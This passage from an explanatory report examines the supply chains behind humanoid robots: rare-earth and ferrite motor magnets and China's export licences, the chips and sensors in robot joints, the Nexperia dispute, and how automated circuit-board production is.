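
These are idealised calculations, not measurements. The International Energy Agency's report *Rare Earth Elements* gives the commonly quoted figure that ferrite has about a tenth of neodymium's magnetic strength. That figure refers to the energy a magnet can store in a gap, which grows with the square of its remanence. Torque grows only in proportion to the field, so the ferrite motor keeps almost a third of the neodymium motor's torque.

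Spokes are harder to fit into a robot than into a car because many joint motors are thin rings, with wiring or a reducer in the middle. If the rotor has only 8 mm of depth for its spokes, the field falls to about 0.28 tesla, slightly less than with ferrite magnets on the surface.

A larger rotor could restore the torque but would add weight. Suppose a humanoid has 22 neodymium motors that weigh 0.3 kg each, or 6.6 kg in all. Motors with surface-mounted ferrite magnets would need about 3.25 times the volume to produce the same torque, and together might weigh 21 kg. Adding 15 kg to a robot the size of Unitree's 35 kg G1 would also require stronger leg motors. Higher gear ratios could make up for part of the lost torque, but the joints would move more slowly.

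An industrial arm can tolerate heavier motors, especially near its base. Makers built electric arms for several years before neodymium magnets came on the market. Some of those arms may have used samarium-cobalt magnets, which also contain a rare earth, but ferrite and aluminium-nickel-cobalt magnets were common in motors at the time.

### Motors with no permanent magnets

A motor can also create its entire magnetic field with electric current. This design is attractive for closing the production loop because it needs little besides steel, copper or aluminium, and insulation.

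| Motor | How the rotor turns | Where it is established | Problem in a joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous reluctance | Shaped steel lines up with the moving field | Pumps and fans | Less torque for its size |
| Switched reluctance | Coils pull on steel teeth one after another | Some industrial drives | Uneven torque and noise |
| Induction | The stator's field drives currents in metal bars | Factory motors, some cars | The rotor heats up, even while holding still |
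| Wound rotor | Coils take the place of the magnets | Some cars | Coils need space and a power connection |

A short calculation shows why a wound rotor suits a car better than a joint. To match neodymium's 1.04 tesla across a 0.75 mm gap, each pole needs

*NI* = *Bg* / μ₀ ≈ 620 ampere-turns,

where *NI* is the current multiplied by the number of turns and μ₀ is the magnetic constant. At 5 amps per square millimetre, that takes 124 mm² of copper on each side of the pole, a block about 11 mm square before insulation. On a ten-pole rotor 60 mm across, a pole is only 19 mm wide, so the copper would leave hardly any room for steel. A 3 mm magnet does the same job. In a much larger car motor, the gap is only slightly wider and there is far more space for copper, often with liquid cooling as well.

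Power is torque multiplied by speed, so a car can also get enough power from a motor with less torque by spinning it faster and gearing it down. Robot joints, however, spend much of their time moving slowly or holding a load. A stationary motor does no mechanical work, so its efficiency is zero whatever its type. Joint motors are better compared by how much heat they produce for a given torque, which efficiency ratings for pumps and cars don't measure.

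The IEA credits rare-earth motors with energy savings of 20–40% over ordinary ones. Savings that large are impossible when replacing a good large induction motor, which already turns more than 90% of its electrical power into motion. They are more plausible when replacing small, old or lightly loaded motors.

New magnets could eventually make the choice easier. Iron nitride contains no rare earths, and in theory it could store nearly as much energy as good neodymium magnets. The American company Niron Magnetics has begun building a factory for it in Minnesota, with cars and electronics as its first markets. But the IEA places the material between laboratory and pilot stage, with limited heat stability and unproven durability. Composites based on iron-cobalt or improved ferrites store 1.2 to 1.5 times as much energy as ferrite. By the square rule, using them in place of ferrite would raise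 a motor's torque by only 10–22%.

No maker appears to have shown a humanoid whose main joints use ferrite or magnet-free electric motors. The closest well-known precedent is Boston Dynamics' older Atlas, which the company retired in 2024. It ran and did backflips with hydraulic joints, so it needed an electric motor to pump the oil but not a motor at every joint.

### From ore to magnet

Turning mined ore into a neodymium magnet takes many steps, and China's share of production is largest at the last one. The table shows the IEA's percentages for 2024.

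| Stage | What happens | China's share | Main difficulty elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Machines crush and concentrate hard ore, or chemicals wash rare earths out of clay | 60% | Cleaner ways to treat clay |
| Separation | Acids and solvents split the mixture into single oxides | 91% | Missing data on how each ore behaves |
| Metal | Electric current or another metal strips oxygen from the oxide | No separate figure | Energy-efficient equipment |
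| Alloy powder | A caster makes thin flakes and a mill grinds them | No separate figure | Few suppliers of casters |
| Pressing and sintering | A magnetic field aligns the powder, a press compacts it and a furnace fuses it | 94% of sintered magnets | Presses and furnace know-how |
| Finishing | Machines cut, coat and magnetise the block | Included above | Fast, precise cutting |

Separation takes dozens to hundreds of stages because the elements are chemically so similar. At each stage, the mixture passes between two liquids, and slightly more of one element moves across. Manufacturers have to press the powder in a magnetic field so that its tiny crystals point the same way. Sintering then fuses the crystals without melting the whole block. The coating protects the iron-rich magnet from rust.

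The US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates that mines produced 390,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025. China produced 270,000 tonnes of this, or 69%, according to DevelopmentAid's *Top 10 countries by rare earth elements production*, which uses USGS data. These figures cover all rare earths, including the cheap ones that magnets don't need. China's share of refining is falling. IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts it at 85% in 2025 and projects 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time.

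New mines alone would not end the dependence on China. By 2035, planned magnet production outside China would use only about a third of the rare earths from mines outside China. The IEA reports that specialised equipment for making metal, alloys and magnets can cost 5 to 12 times as much from non-Chinese suppliers, and that delivery often takes two to three times as long.

Magnets that run hot also need two scarcer elements, dysprosium and terbium, to resist demagnetisation. A neodymium magnet weakens as it warms, and if it gets hot enough, the field from the motor's own coils can permanently demagnetise it. Standard neodymium grades work up to about 80 °C, while special grades can work at 150 °C or more. In high-performance electric-car motors, dysprosium and terbium make up about 8.5–11% of the magnet by weight. More than 40% of the dysprosium and terbium mined in 2024 came from Myanmar,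 where much of the mining is informal, and most of the rest came from China.

Magnet makers can use less of both elements by applying them to the finished magnet and heating it so that they spread along the boundaries between crystals, where they help most. The IEA counts only one supplier of equipment for this process outside China, and it charges around 12 times the Chinese price. Robot designers can also reduce the need for these elements by keeping the motor cool, although that is difficult in a sealed joint next to a gearbox and a circuit board.

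### Building the motor

The rest of the motor is more familiar to make. A press punches thin sheets, called laminations, from a roll of electrical steel and stacks them to form the stator. The sheets reduce the wasteful currents that the changing magnetic field would drive through a solid block. A machine then insulates the slots, and a hollow needle winds copper wire around the teeth. Some makers wind each tooth separately, so the machine can reach it more easily, and then join the teeth into a ring. The wire ends need cutting, stripping and joining to terminals before resin fixes the coils in place.

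To make the rotor, a worker or a machine glues the magnets to a steel ring. Magnetised neodymium pieces can snap together hard enough to chip, so makers often fit them unmagnetised and then magnetise the whole rotor with a pulse from a large coil. Finally, they balance the rotor, fit it into the stator, and test the motor.

Machines can do all of this in large volumes, and Fanuc describes no human role in the assembly of its motors. Small production runs involve more handwork, because a winding machine may need new tooling for each stator design and a skilled person can sometimes pack more copper into a slot than a machine can. At 22 motors each, the 16,000 humanoids built in 2025 needed about 350,000 motors, spread over many designs. Larger orders for fewer designs would make full automation easier to justify.

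### Export licences for robot arms

China first used rare-earth exports as leverage on a large scale in 2010, when its quotas and licences helped raise some prices tenfold. It removed the controls after the World Trade Organization ruled against them. Japan's government and manufacturers redesigned products to use less rare-earth material, and Japanese demand for it is still almost 30% lower than in 2010. In 2023 China restricted exports of rare-earth processing technology and equipment.

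On 4 April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some car factories outside China cut production or closed temporarily.

On Tesla's earnings call that month, Elon Musk said that the company's Optimus humanoid "was affected" too, because the actuators in its arms use permanent magnets (Adamas Intelligence, *Musk on rare earth export restrictions*, 2025). He explained that the arm motors have to fit into a small space without overheating (McKenna, *Elon Musk says Tesla will have ‘thousands’ of Optimus robots*, 2025). China wanted assurances that the magnets had no military purpose, and a Shanghai lawyer expected licences for the United States to take at least six months. Musk also said that Tesla's cars, on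 the whole, don't need such magnets, which seems to conflict with Tesla's use of permanent-magnet motors since the Model 3.

China later granted licences, and exports recovered. Some magnet makers tried replacing dysprosium and terbium with gadolinium or holmium. Gadolinium was already on the April list, and on 9 October 2025 China added holmium and four other elements. The new rules also covered more processing equipment. From December, they would have applied to foreign-made parts and assemblies that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese processing technology. A German company could then have needed a Chinese licence to export a robot with Chinese magnets.

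Those October rules never took full effect. China suspended them for a year in November 2025, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The wider trade truce expires the same day, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In late November, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China.

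The suspension doesn't cover the April 2025 licences. *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the small news outlet Global Rift, says that exporters still need them case by case. A neodymium magnet without any of the listed elements should escape this requirement, so a motor that stays cool enough to use one has a political advantage as well as a technical one. The April list covers materials and magnets, not finished motors, so a foreign robot maker could presumably buy complete joints from China, but it would then depend on China for even more of the robot.

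### A political dependence, for now

Robots need little rare-earth magnet material. A ring of magnets 3 mm thick on the example rotor weighs about 64 grams, so a humanoid with 22 such motors would contain about 1.4 kg, less than the 2–4 kg in an electric car's motor. This figure is a geometric estimate, not a measurement of a real humanoid, and it excludes the hands. China exported 57,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2025, enough for about 40 million such humanoids.

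A company or government that feared an embargo could therefore stockpile magnets. Those for a million humanoids would weigh 1,400 tonnes and, packed solid, fit into a cube less than 6 metres on each side. But magnets are made in particular shapes and grades, so a stock made for one motor may not suit its successor. Storing metal or alloy would be more flexible, but only for a country with plants that can turn it into magnets.

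The amount in the ground is more of a concern for the heavy rare earths than for neodymium. World reserves of rare earths exceed 90 million tonnes, or about 230 years of production at the 2025 rate, and roughly half of them are outside China. A billion humanoids would need only about 420,000 tonnes, assuming that rare earths make up 30% of each magnet. But that is more than four years of current demand for magnet rare earths across all industries, so refineries and magnet plants would limit such a build-up long before the reserves ran out. New mines would also be slow to open, as projects outside China take about eight years on average.

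Labour is a smaller obstacle than politics or plant capacity, though China's lead depends partly on skill. Bayan Obo in China, the world's largest rare-earth mine, already uses remote-controlled machinery, and presses and furnaces form the magnets. According to the IEA, newcomers lack the practical knowledge to sinter magnets to specification and cut them quickly, which takes training and practice to acquire. Lee's doubts about restarting chip plants from textbooks also apply here, on a smaller scale. A robot workforce that took over a working Chinese magnet plant would inherit its settings and equipment, but one that had to build its own plant would need to rediscover much of this knowledge by trial and error.

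## Which chips and sensors does a robot need?

A robot's motors need chips to switch current through their coils at the right moments. Xiao (2026), in *How Many Chips Does It Take to Build a Humanoid Robot?*, estimates that a humanoid needs 1,000 to 2,000 chips, about ten times as many as an ordinary industrial robot. Nearly all are mature-node chips, made with older processes whose features are 28 nanometres or larger. Only the main processor and its memory need finer features. Mature-node chips are light and mostly cheap, but a robot can't work without them, and in 2025 a shortage of very simple ones stopped car production lines.

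### From command to torque

Suppose a humanoid's main computer decides that the elbow should bend to 45 degrees. It sends this target over a network inside the robot, usually a type of Ethernet or CAN-FD, a fast version of the network that links electronics in cars. At the elbow, a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) receives the target, and the following steps begin:

1. The microcontroller compares the target with the angle from the encoder and calculates the torque that would close the gap. Torque is proportional to current, so this also gives a target current.
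2. It compares that target with the measured current and uses the rotor's angle to work out a voltage for each of the motor's three sets of coils.
3. A gate driver amplifies the microcontroller's weak signals so that they can switch large transistors quickly.
4. Six power transistors, two for each set of coils, connect the coils to the battery and disconnect them thousands of times a second. A coil connected to a 48-volt battery for a quarter of the time gets 12 volts on average.
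5. The motor turns, the encoders report the new angles, and the microcontroller calculates again.

According to Texas Instruments' *Motor Control in Humanoid Robots* (2025), the position loop runs 1,000 to 4,000 times a second, the current loop runs more than 10,000 times a second, and the transistors switch at 8 to 32 kilohertz. The main computer can be much slower. Chi and colleagues report that the Berkeley humanoid's main computer exchanges data with the joints 250 times a second.

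The current loop has to be fast because the motor spins much faster than the joint. At 2,000 revolutions per minute, a motor turns 1.2 degrees in a ten-thousandth of a second, but 48 degrees between two messages from the Berkeley computer. If its rotor has ten magnets, the magnetic pattern repeats five times per turn, so 48 degrees is two-thirds of a cycle. Current timed for the old position would push the rotor backwards. The microcontroller therefore usually sits beside the motor, although one chip can serve several motors. Another design from Texas Instruments controls six motors, with a new calculation every 62.5 microseconds.

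### Counting the chips

Texas Instruments' *48V 1kW Robot Joint Motor Control With Industrial Communication Reference Design* (2025) describes a complete joint controller on a round board 70 mm across. The board has about 17 chips, and each of the joint's two encoders needs at least one more. Mayoral-Vilches took apart a Unitree G1 for *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) and identified a Rockchip RK3588 processor, SK hynix memory and a flash storage chip on its main board. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adds a depth camera and an inertial sensor to the list.

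The table combines the two designs into an imaginary humanoid with the G1's 23 joints and main board. The G1's real joint electronics are probably simpler.

| Part | Number | Manufacturing process |
|---|---|---|
| Joint microcontrollers | 23 | Mature |
| Pairs of power transistors with gate drivers | 69 | Mature, in gallium nitride |
| Current sensors | 69 | Mature |
| Encoders | 46 | Mature |
| Network chips in the joints | 46 | Mature |
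| Power supplies, small memories and signal chips in the joints | About 180 | Mature |
| Inertial sensor | 1 | Mature, with tiny moving parts |
| Depth camera | 1 module with several chips | Mostly mature |
| Force or torque sensors | None to several | Metal gauges read by mature chips |
| Main processor | 1 | 8 nanometres |
| Main memory and storage | 2 or more | Specialised fine-featured memory processes |
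| Wi-Fi and power management | Several | Mostly mature |

The total is about 450 chips. Texas Instruments describes humanoids with up to 70 powered joints, most of the extra ones in the hands. At 19 chips per joint, 70 joints would need over 1,300 chips, which fits Xiao's range.

Infineon estimates that a humanoid contains about $500 worth of the kinds of chip it sells, and STMicroelectronics' *Humanoid robots* gives $600. Infineon's figure leaves out the large central processors, according to All About Industries' *How Infineon powers the joints of humanoid robots with GaN*. These numbers are plausible, since the Berkeley robot's 22 driver boards and encoders cost $484, although chipmakers have a reason to talk up this market. Xiao puts chips at about 10% of a humanoid's parts cost in 2025 and forecasts 21.3% by 2031, mostly because robots will run more AI on board.

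### Could the main processor be somewhere else?

A robot could do without its most advanced chip if a data centre ran its AI model. One large processor could serve several robots and keep working while one of them recharged. But a round trip through optical fibre to a data centre 1,000 km away takes at least 10 milliseconds, a hundred times too long for the current loop. The network equipment and the AI model add further delay.

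Balance is also hard to control from a distance. When a standing robot starts to tip, its tilt grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) roughly every

√(*h*/*g*)

seconds, where *h* is the height of its centre of mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 0.7 metres this is 0.27 seconds. A delay of 50 milliseconds lets the tilt grow by about 20%, which a good controller might handle, but if the connection drops for half a second, it grows more than sixfold. A robot on wheels can simply stop.

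Designers therefore split the work between the robot and remote computers. In the small wheeled robot that *LICOA* (2026) describes, a microcontroller runs the motor loops, so network delays affect only the arrival of new targets. The G1 computes its own movements, using about one and a half processor cores for the main motion program, while its chat software exchanges data with a remote server. A remote AI could also choose which part to pick up next, since a decision every second or so is often enough. Each robot would then need one fewer advanced chip, but its joints would still need hundreds of mature-node chips, and a network failure could stop every robot in a factory at once. A server inside the factory would reduce the delay and the risk of losing the connection.

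### Silicon, silicon carbide and gallium nitride

The power transistors in a humanoid's joints handle about 48 volts and, in the strongest joints, up to 100 amps. Silicon MOSFETs, the standard transistors for such voltages, work well at these levels, and the Berkeley robot walks using them on $19 boards. Industrial arms typically run their motors from about 320 volts and often use IGBTs, another type of silicon switch. Electronics For You's *GaN inverter reference design for robotics* reports that heat losses in IGBTs can require a heat sink that fills more than 30% of the drive's volume.

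Gallium nitride transistors switch faster than silicon ones and lose less energy each time they switch. The two transistors in a pair must never conduct together, because that would short-circuit the battery, so the controller pauses between switching one off and the other on. According to Machine Design, the pause is about 1 microsecond for silicon MOSFETs and 10 to 20 nanoseconds for gallium nitride. With two pauses per cycle, the pauses take up 4% of the time for silicon at 20 kilohertz. At 100 kilohertz they would take up 20% for silicon and at most 0.4% for gallium nitride. Electronic Design's *GaN Powers High-Efficiency Motor Joints in Humanoid Robots* cites a Texas Instruments engineer who says gallium nitride can handle more than 100 kilohertz.

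Faster switching makes the current smoother and allows smaller capacitors, and lower losses mean less heat. Reducing heat is useful in a joint, where Texas Instruments rules out fans and wants the outer surface to stay below 55 °C so that it can't burn anyone. The company sells these transistors, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

Silicon carbide withstands high voltages and is common in the drives of electric cars. It could be useful in large industrial arms and in chargers, but has little advantage at 48 volts.

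China produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium, so the newer transistors add another dependence on one country. This dependence is mild, because the gallium nitride layer on a chip is only a few micrometres thick and robot makers could go back to silicon if they accepted slightly larger, hotter joints.

### Measuring angle and balance

An optical encoder shines light through a disc with fine lines, and detectors count the lines as they pass. Two detectors a quarter of a line apart show which way the disc is turning. A magnetic encoder is simpler and tolerates dirt better. A small magnet turns with the shaft above a chip that measures the magnetic field in two perpendicular directions, *B*x and *B*y. The angle is

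*θ* = arctan(*B*y / *B*x),

with the signs of the two fields giving the correct quarter of the circle.

The Berkeley robot's $3 encoder is a magnetic chip, the AS5600 from the Austrian company ams OSRAM. It divides a turn into 4,096 steps of 5.3 arcminutes. If the encoder is on the motor side of a 100:1 reducer, one step corresponds to a twentieth of an arcminute at the joint. If it is on the output side of a shoulder, one step corresponds to about 1 mm of movement at a hand 0.7 metres away. Measuring the joint directly to within an arcminute takes at least 21,600 steps per turn, which requires a better chip or an optical disc.

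An encoder with fine steps can still be inaccurate. If an optical disc with a 15 mm radius sits 10 micrometres off-centre, its readings are wrong by up to 2.3 arcminutes. To calibrate an encoder, a machine turns it slowly next to a more accurate one, records the error at many angles and stores a table of corrections. The motor controller also needs to be set for the angle between the encoder's zero and the magnets. It usually sends a steady current through the coils, which pulls the rotor to a known position, and records the reading. Machines can do both jobs without human help. Well-known makers of precision encoders include Heidenhain in Germany and Tamagawa and Nikon in Japan. Infineon and Texas Instruments, among others, sell magnetic sensor chips.

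A humanoid needs an inertial sensor to balance. The sensor chip contains a tiny silicon weight on silicon springs and detects how far acceleration or rotation shifts the weight. Phones contain similar sensors, and the Berkeley robot uses a cheap one. *AGILOped* (2025) reports that agile robots have had to rely on units costing around $1,000, because turning the raw measurements into a fast, precise estimate of tilt is difficult. Its own open design produces such an estimate for $30.

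### Measuring force

Most force and torque sensors measure how much a piece of metal bends. A strain gauge is a thin zigzag of foil glued to the metal, and its electrical resistance rises as it stretches:

Δ*R*/*R* = *k* × *ε*,

where *ε* is the fraction by which the metal stretches and *k* is about 2 for common foils. A stretch of 0.05% changes the resistance by only 0.1%. Sensor makers therefore connect four gauges in a bridge circuit, which turns this change into about 5 millivolts from a 5-volt supply. A chip then amplifies the signal.

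A wrist sensor that measures forces and torques in all three directions has at least six such signals, and each load affects several of them. To calibrate it, a technician or a machine applies known loads from many directions and calculates the 36 numbers that convert signals into loads. Temperature changes and overloads can shift the sensor's zero point, so the robot has to reset it from time to time. Gluing tiny gauges onto odd-shaped metal parts is delicate work that people often do by hand. Established makers include ATI in the United States, Schunk in Germany and Sunrise Instruments in China.

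Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes enough torque sensors for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and enough high-resolution encoders for the same number. That is almost 80 times the number built in 2025 and more than twice their ceiling for planetary reducers. They think the true ceilings are probably higher, as with roller screws. Cameras and tiny silicon sensors are much further from any limit, at 7 billion and 31 billion a year.

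Robots can also do without many torque sensors. A motor's current indicates its torque, though friction makes small forces hard to detect. With a 100:1 reducer, friction of 0.05 newton-metres at the motor is equivalent to 5 newton-metres at the joint. The joint's two encoders can also be used to estimate torque by measuring how far the gear twists. Harmonic Drive gives an example of a gear that twists 2.5 arcminutes under 60 newton-metres. With that gear, an encoder with 131,072 steps per turn could detect changes of about 4 newton-metres. Either method would be accurate enough for lifting a box, but pressing in a bearing requires a dedicated sensor, at least at the wrist.

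### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips, many of which sell for a few cents. Robots use similar parts in their power supplies and motor drivers. Nexperia makes many of its wafers, silicon discs that each hold thousands of chips, in Europe. It packaged most of its chips in China, where machines cut up the wafers and seal each chip in plastic with metal contacts.

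At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government took effective control of Nexperia, citing national security. A Dutch court then suspended its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng. In October, China blocked exports of chips from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Honda had to halt production of some cars and Mercedes-Benz looked for alternatives, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Carmakers can't always switch quickly even to a nearly identical part, because they have to test it first.

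China lifted the export ban after Trump and Xi met in late October, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. But the two halves of the company had stopped cooperating. The Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant and said the plant had ignored its instructions. The supply was still suspended in August 2026, according to Wingtech's account in *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

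The dispute has since moved to the courts. Wingtech sued Nexperia in China for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in May 2026, and a Chinese court later froze some of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia is suing Wingtech in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reports that in mid-November a Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims and not to obstruct Nexperia's business, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal.

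No robot maker is known to have stopped production over Nexperia, but the case shows that a missing cheap part can stop a production line just as a missing expensive one can. It also shows that a chip's country of origin can be hard to name. Neither half of Nexperia could operate as before without the other.

### New plants and the people in them

China has roughly a third of the world's mature-node capacity and is adding more than any other country. Taiwan is the other large centre for contract chipmaking. Many makers of power chips and sensors, including Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Texas Instruments, also run their own plants in Europe, the United States and Asia.

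New chip plants take years to build. Texas Instruments took about three years and seven months to get from breaking ground on its plant in Sherman, Texas, in May 2022 to starting production in December 2025. The Taiwanese company TSMC took about two years and eight months at Kumamoto, Japan. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could be ready in six to nine months, so a sudden boom in robots would have to rely on existing chip plants for its first few years.

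Those plants could supply many robots. TSMC planned for its first Kumamoto plant to make 55,000 wafers a month with about 1,700 employees. If an average chip measures 10 square millimetres, a wafer yields around 6,000 working chips. A million humanoids with 1,500 chips each would then need 250,000 wafers, less than five months of the plant's output. In practice, many plants would make these chips, because sensors, power transistors and microcontrollers need different processes.

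By the same arithmetic, making the wafers for a thousand humanoids takes less than one person-year of work at the plant. In a modern plant, overhead vehicles carry wafers in sealed boxes from machine to machine, and the machines load themselves. People maintain and repair the equipment and work out why a batch has gone wrong. In older plants that use smaller wafers, people often carry the boxes too.

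Packaging and testing need more labour per chip. Machines saw the wafer, attach wires thinner than a hair, mould the plastic and test the finished chips, but at many plants people still move trays between machines, load materials and change tooling. A capable robot could probably take over carrying the trays fairly soon. Repairing the machines in a wafer plant is much harder, and Lee's argument about unwritten know-how is strongest there.

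### Could a robot industry stockpile chips?

Chips are among the easiest robot parts to store, since they are light and usually last for years in dry, sealed packs. If the average packaged chip weighs 0.1 grams, the 1,500 in a humanoid weigh 150 grams. The chips for a million humanoids would weigh 150 tonnes, about a tenth as much as the magnets, and two large cargo planes could carry them. By Infineon's and STMicroelectronics' estimates, they would cost $500 million to $600 million, excluding the main processors.

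As with magnets, it is hard to choose what to store. A robot contains perhaps a hundred different kinds of chip, and running out of any one can stop production. Companies can store unpackaged wafers instead of finished chips, but then they need a packaging plant, as Nexperia's customers found out. Main processors are the worst chips to store because they are expensive and soon out of date.

A stockpile of chips that would last ten years at today's rate of robot production would run out in less than three and a half years if production doubled every year. Building a new chip plant takes about that long, so the stockpile could cover the wait only if construction started at once.

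## How automated is circuit board production?

Chips need a printed circuit board to hold them in place and connect them to each other. When a factory makes one board design in large numbers, machines do nearly all the work of placing the small parts. People still load the machines, add awkward parts, repair faults and fit the finished board into its housing. Small batches take much more labour per board, because someone has to prepare the line for each new design.

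### Making the bare board

A bare board consists of copper patterns separated by layers of glass fibre and resin, with copper-lined holes connecting the copper layers. Manufacturers usually make several boards side by side on a panel and cut them apart later. *Introduction to Printed Circuit Fabrication for the PCB Designer*, a guide from the design-software company Altium, shows six on one panel. The table follows the order of work in AdvancedPCB's *The PCB Fabrication Process* (2026) and Altium's *A Day in the Life of the PCB Manufacturing Process*. The table's last column describes a typical plant, and the newest plants need fewer people.

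| Stage | What happens | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Software turns the design into images and drilling programs | Check the design and ask the customer about errors |
| Imaging | Ultraviolet light hardens a film on the copper in the pattern of the wiring | Load panels and keep dust away |
| Etching | Chemicals dissolve the unprotected copper | Test and adjust the chemicals |
| Lamination | A hot press fuses the layers | Stack and align the layers |
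| Drilling | Fast spindles drill the holes | Load panels and replace worn drills |
| Plating | Chemical baths and electric current line the holes with copper | Test the baths and trace faults |
| Outer layers | Imaging and etching create the outside wiring | Same as for the inner layers |
| Solder mask | A coating covers everything except the pads where parts will go | Prepare the coating and check it |
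| Electrical test | Probes check for breaks and short circuits | Load boards and investigate failures |

Conveyors and robots can carry panels between these machines. Controlling the chemistry is harder. Most holes are drilled 0.13 mm wider than their finished size to leave room for the copper, according to VSE's *PCB Fabrication*. If a plating bath drifts, the copper may be too thin and crack months later, even though the board passed its electrical test. I-Connect007's *Fresh PCB Concepts* reports that experienced workers can tell by touch when layers are at risk of separating and can diagnose a plating line by its sound. In the United States, many of these workers are close to retirement, and manuals can't easily replace what they know.

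At least one plant has removed most of this labour. The American manufacturer Whelen used to buy its boards from China, then built its own factory, which Altium's *The eSmart Factory Comes to PCB Fabrication* calls "totally automated, with no production workers". The plant presumably still employs engineers and maintenance staff. Whelen built it to supply its own products, so it probably had to make fewer kinds of board than a factory that takes outside orders.

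### Putting on the parts

Surface-mount assembly, in which machines place and solder parts onto the surface of the board, is more automated still. A printer spreads solder paste, a mixture of tiny metal balls and flux, through a steel stencil onto the pads. Cameras then measure each deposit, since too little paste makes a weak joint and too much can connect two pads. Placement machines pick parts from reels of tape with suction nozzles, photograph each part to correct its angle, and press it into the sticky paste. A reflow oven then melts the solder. Cameras inspect the finished joints, and X-rays reveal the ones hidden under chips. The Californian assembler JAVAD EMS already had automatic equipment for all three inspections in 2020, according to Evertiq's *JAVAD EMS picks up robotic soldering system* (2020).

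The fastest placement head described in ASMPT's *SIPLACE V platform* (2025) places up to 52,500 small parts an hour, to within about 25 micrometres. The company's head for large, heavy parts places up to 6,000 an hour. In AEI's *FUJI Innovation* (2023), Fuji, a Japanese competitor, quotes up to 90,000 parts an hour for one of its machines.

These speeds make it possible to estimate the time for one joint's drive board. Udinmwen (2026), in *This American factory claims to beat Chinese PCB suppliers on speed*, describes a motor-controller board with four layers and 118 components of 38 kinds. Placing *n* parts at a rate of *r* per hour takes

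*t* = 3,600 × *n* / *r*

seconds. If 108 of the parts are small, ASMPT's fast head needs 7.4 seconds for them. The slower head needs 6 seconds for the other ten, and it can work on one board while the fast head works on the next. Real production rarely reaches these rates, and ASMPT itself says that conventional machines fall further behind their benchmarks as the work gets more complex. At half speed, the line would finish a board about every 15 seconds. Each board might spend ten minutes on the line, mostly in the oven and on conveyors, but many boards travel through it at once.

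The joint boards for a humanoid with 23 joints would then take less than six minutes of the line's time. Running continuously, one line could make the joint boards for all 16,000 humanoids built in 2025 in about nine weeks. Twelve lines could make enough for a million humanoids a year. Placement capacity is therefore very unlikely to limit robot production.

Few defect rates are public. Siemens's electronics plant in Amberg, Germany, had a reported quality rate of 99.9988% in 2014, or 12 defects per million. If the plant counted finished products, one in 83,000 was faulty. If it counted individual placements, about one in 700 boards with 118 parts would have a fault, and roughly 3% of humanoids would receive at least one faulty joint board unless inspection caught the fault.

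### Where people still step in

Even at Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing, people load components into the surface-mount machines, according to Duc's *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (2026). Fuji sells a robot that takes feeders, the cassettes that hold reels of components, from a buffer station and loads them into the machines, according to Electronics Online's *FUJI Smart Factory Platform NXTR A model* (2025). The robot can also swap feeders for the next product, but a person or another machine still has to fill the buffer station.

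Motor boards often also need through-hole parts, such as power connectors and large capacitors. These parts have metal legs that pass through the board, so they are harder to pull off than surface-mounted parts. Although the legs bend easily and the parts come in many shapes, Fuji makes machines that insert them. At the German company GLAUB, a collaborative robot inserts them for small batches, according to ABB's *YuMi takes over THT assembly*.

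Rework is harder to automate because faults vary. A technician has to find the cause, heat the joint, remove the part without damaging its neighbours and solder in a new one. JAVAD bought a soldering robot partly because skilled hand solderers were hard to find, but such a robot is most useful when the locations of the joints are known in advance.

Boards that must withstand moisture also need a protective coating. Machines can spray it, but people often cover the connectors first and uncover them afterwards. Someone then has to fit the board into the robot's joint, line it up with the encoder, press its hot chips against metal for cooling and tighten the screws. Connecting the cables comes last and is a separate, difficult problem.

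### Robots try the leftover jobs

The most detailed recent test took place on a motor production line in South Korea. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes automating the one station that still needed continuous handwork, where a worker pushed three power cables through holes in a circuit board and soldered them. The cable tips had only 0.3 to 0.6 mm of clearance. One robot arm handled the motor and cables while another held the soldering iron. When a force sensor detected a stuck cable, the arm pulled back a few millimetres and tried again.

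The system learned each task from less than 20 minutes of real-world data. It made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. Excluding pauses, it averaged 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for experienced workers. Two of the 324 cable operations failed, for a success rate of 99.4%. But each motor has three cables, so the two failures could have affected two motors, or 1.9% of the total.

A person still had to load parts and remove finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes. Before the soldering was automated, one operator spent about 319 seconds on each motor at this stage, including 163 on soldering, so the robot freed at most about half of the operator's time. The result is strong evidence that robots can do this kind of work, but the robot's maker ran the test, and five hours is too short to show much about wear or rare faults.

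Nvidia and Foxconn had more trouble with AI servers, whose assembly the software company Instrumental describes as "largely manual". ServerNews' *Машины, которые делают машины* (2026) reports that by October 2026 their robots could install a metal power bar, with screws at 16 points, in 160 seconds and with a success rate above 95%. The companies were aiming for 124 seconds and 99.5%, and they said the technology wasn't ready for wide use. Plugging in cables was less reliable and also too slow.

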